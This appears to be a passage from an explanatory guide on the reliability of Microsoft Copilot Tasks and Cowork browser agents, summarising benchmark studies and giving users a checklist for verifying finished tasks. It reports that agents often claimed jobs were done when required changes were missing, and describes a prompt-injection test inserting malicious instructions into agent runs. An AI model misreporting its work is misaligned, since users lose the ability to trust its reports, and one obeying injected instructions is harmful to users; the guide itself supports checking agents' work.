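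The closest hands-on evidence is about Cowork, which Microsoft is moving Tasks users to. *Copilot Cowork browser use* (2026), a blogger's first look, describes asking Cowork to build an AI agent in Agent Builder, a Microsoft web app. Cowork filled in the details and connected the correct data sources, but it failed on some repeat attempts. This was one person trying a preview on a complicated website, so it can't provide a success rate, but it does show that a task that worked once can fail when repeated.

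*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger test of how agents handle faulty websites. The researchers built 519 pairs of tasks on seven websites that they ran themselves. In each pair, an agent did the same job on a normal site and on one with a small problem, such as a slow connection, a misaligned label or a "Saved" message that appeared when nothing had been saved. A competent user could work around every problem. The researchers checked the results in the site's underlying data rather than relying on what the agent said it had done.

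The problems cut the success rates of six browser agents by an average of 22.9 percentage points. The best agent, running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, fell from 72.1% to 44.5%. People's success rate fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt at a smaller set of 140 tasks. In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent reported that the job was finished although a required change was missing. Runs with false success messages failed especially often, at a rate of 70%. The correct response to these messages was to check the data again before finishing.

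The exact numbers probably don't apply to Copilot Tasks. The researchers added the problems on purpose, limited each run to 40 actions, and used models that developers have since improved on. The agents also had no user to step in at a payment page. But sites change and connections fail, so the basic weakness is likely to matter for Tasks too.

Yin and colleagues also tested three agents that saw only screenshots. These did much worse even on the normal sites, and they usually failed because of problems such as repeating an action without making progress. If Tasks relies entirely on screenshots, it may get stuck more often than it falsely reports success. Cumbers's 14-hour run would fit that pattern, although the cause is unknown.

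Success rates on other tests vary so widely that they are a poor guide to any particular product. *WebRetriever* (2026) found that agents performed poorly on its tasks, which cover 800 live websites. On a later version of its leaderboard, reproduced in *WebFovea* (2026), the best agent listed used Claude Opus 4.8 and succeeded 47% of the time. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026), Claude's agent succeeded in 91.7% of email tasks, 82.8% of shopping tasks and 79.4% of housing tasks. Fara, the small browser agent from Microsoft's researchers, succeeded in only 13.3% of housing tasks, and the success rate for rental searches in Tasks could fall anywhere between those two housing figures.

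Resistance to prompt injection is even harder to estimate. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which the security company Gray Swan inserted malicious instructions into 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents, where an outside attacker could realistically place them. Gray Swan then checked whether the model carried out the attacker's goal in its next turn. The report warns against reading too much into comparisons between models, partly because Gray Swan trained its automated attacker against Claude. A model's score also wouldn't reflect the filters and approval requests that Microsoft adds to Tasks. Microsoft would need to test the whole product, and it doesn't seem to have published such a test.

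### Checking a finished task

The best evidence comes from the website, mailbox or account where the change was supposed to happen. Yin and colleagues scored each run by asking whether every required change was there and whether anything else had changed. Users can do the same, and for a simple task it should take only a few minutes:

1. Reread the original request and note what should now be different. For a restaurant booking, that might be one table for four at 7 p.m. on Friday.
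2. Open the website or app yourself, without using a link from Copilot's report, and reload the page.
3. Find the record of the change, using the table below. A "success" message in a screenshot isn't enough.
4. Compare the details, especially dates, quantities, recipients and the total price.
5. Look for anything extra, such as a duplicate order, an unexpected message or a deleted file.
6. If something is wrong, pause any schedule before fixing it, so that the next run doesn't repeat the mistake.

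| Finished task | Where to look | What to confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza order | Restaurant's order history, card account | One order, right address and total |
| Message to a plumber | Sent folder or the site's message history | Right recipient, text and attachments |
| Cancelled subscription | Provider's billing page, next card statement | End date and no further charge |
| Study plan | Calendar, original syllabus | Every exam included, no appointments moved |
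| Rental search | The two listing sites | Prices and dates match, nothing obvious missing |
| Slide deck | Original emails and attachments | Figures, names and dates match |

Checking every row of a long report may take longer than doing the search by hand. A reasonable compromise is to open three of the links and run one quick search for apartments that Copilot missed, because the links can only reveal mistakes in the apartments it included.

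A recurring task needs a full check for the first few runs and after any visible change to the website. After that, a check every four weeks would keep failures from going unnoticed for more than about a month. That may be fine for apartment listings, but a task that spends money or cancels a service needs a check every time it runs.
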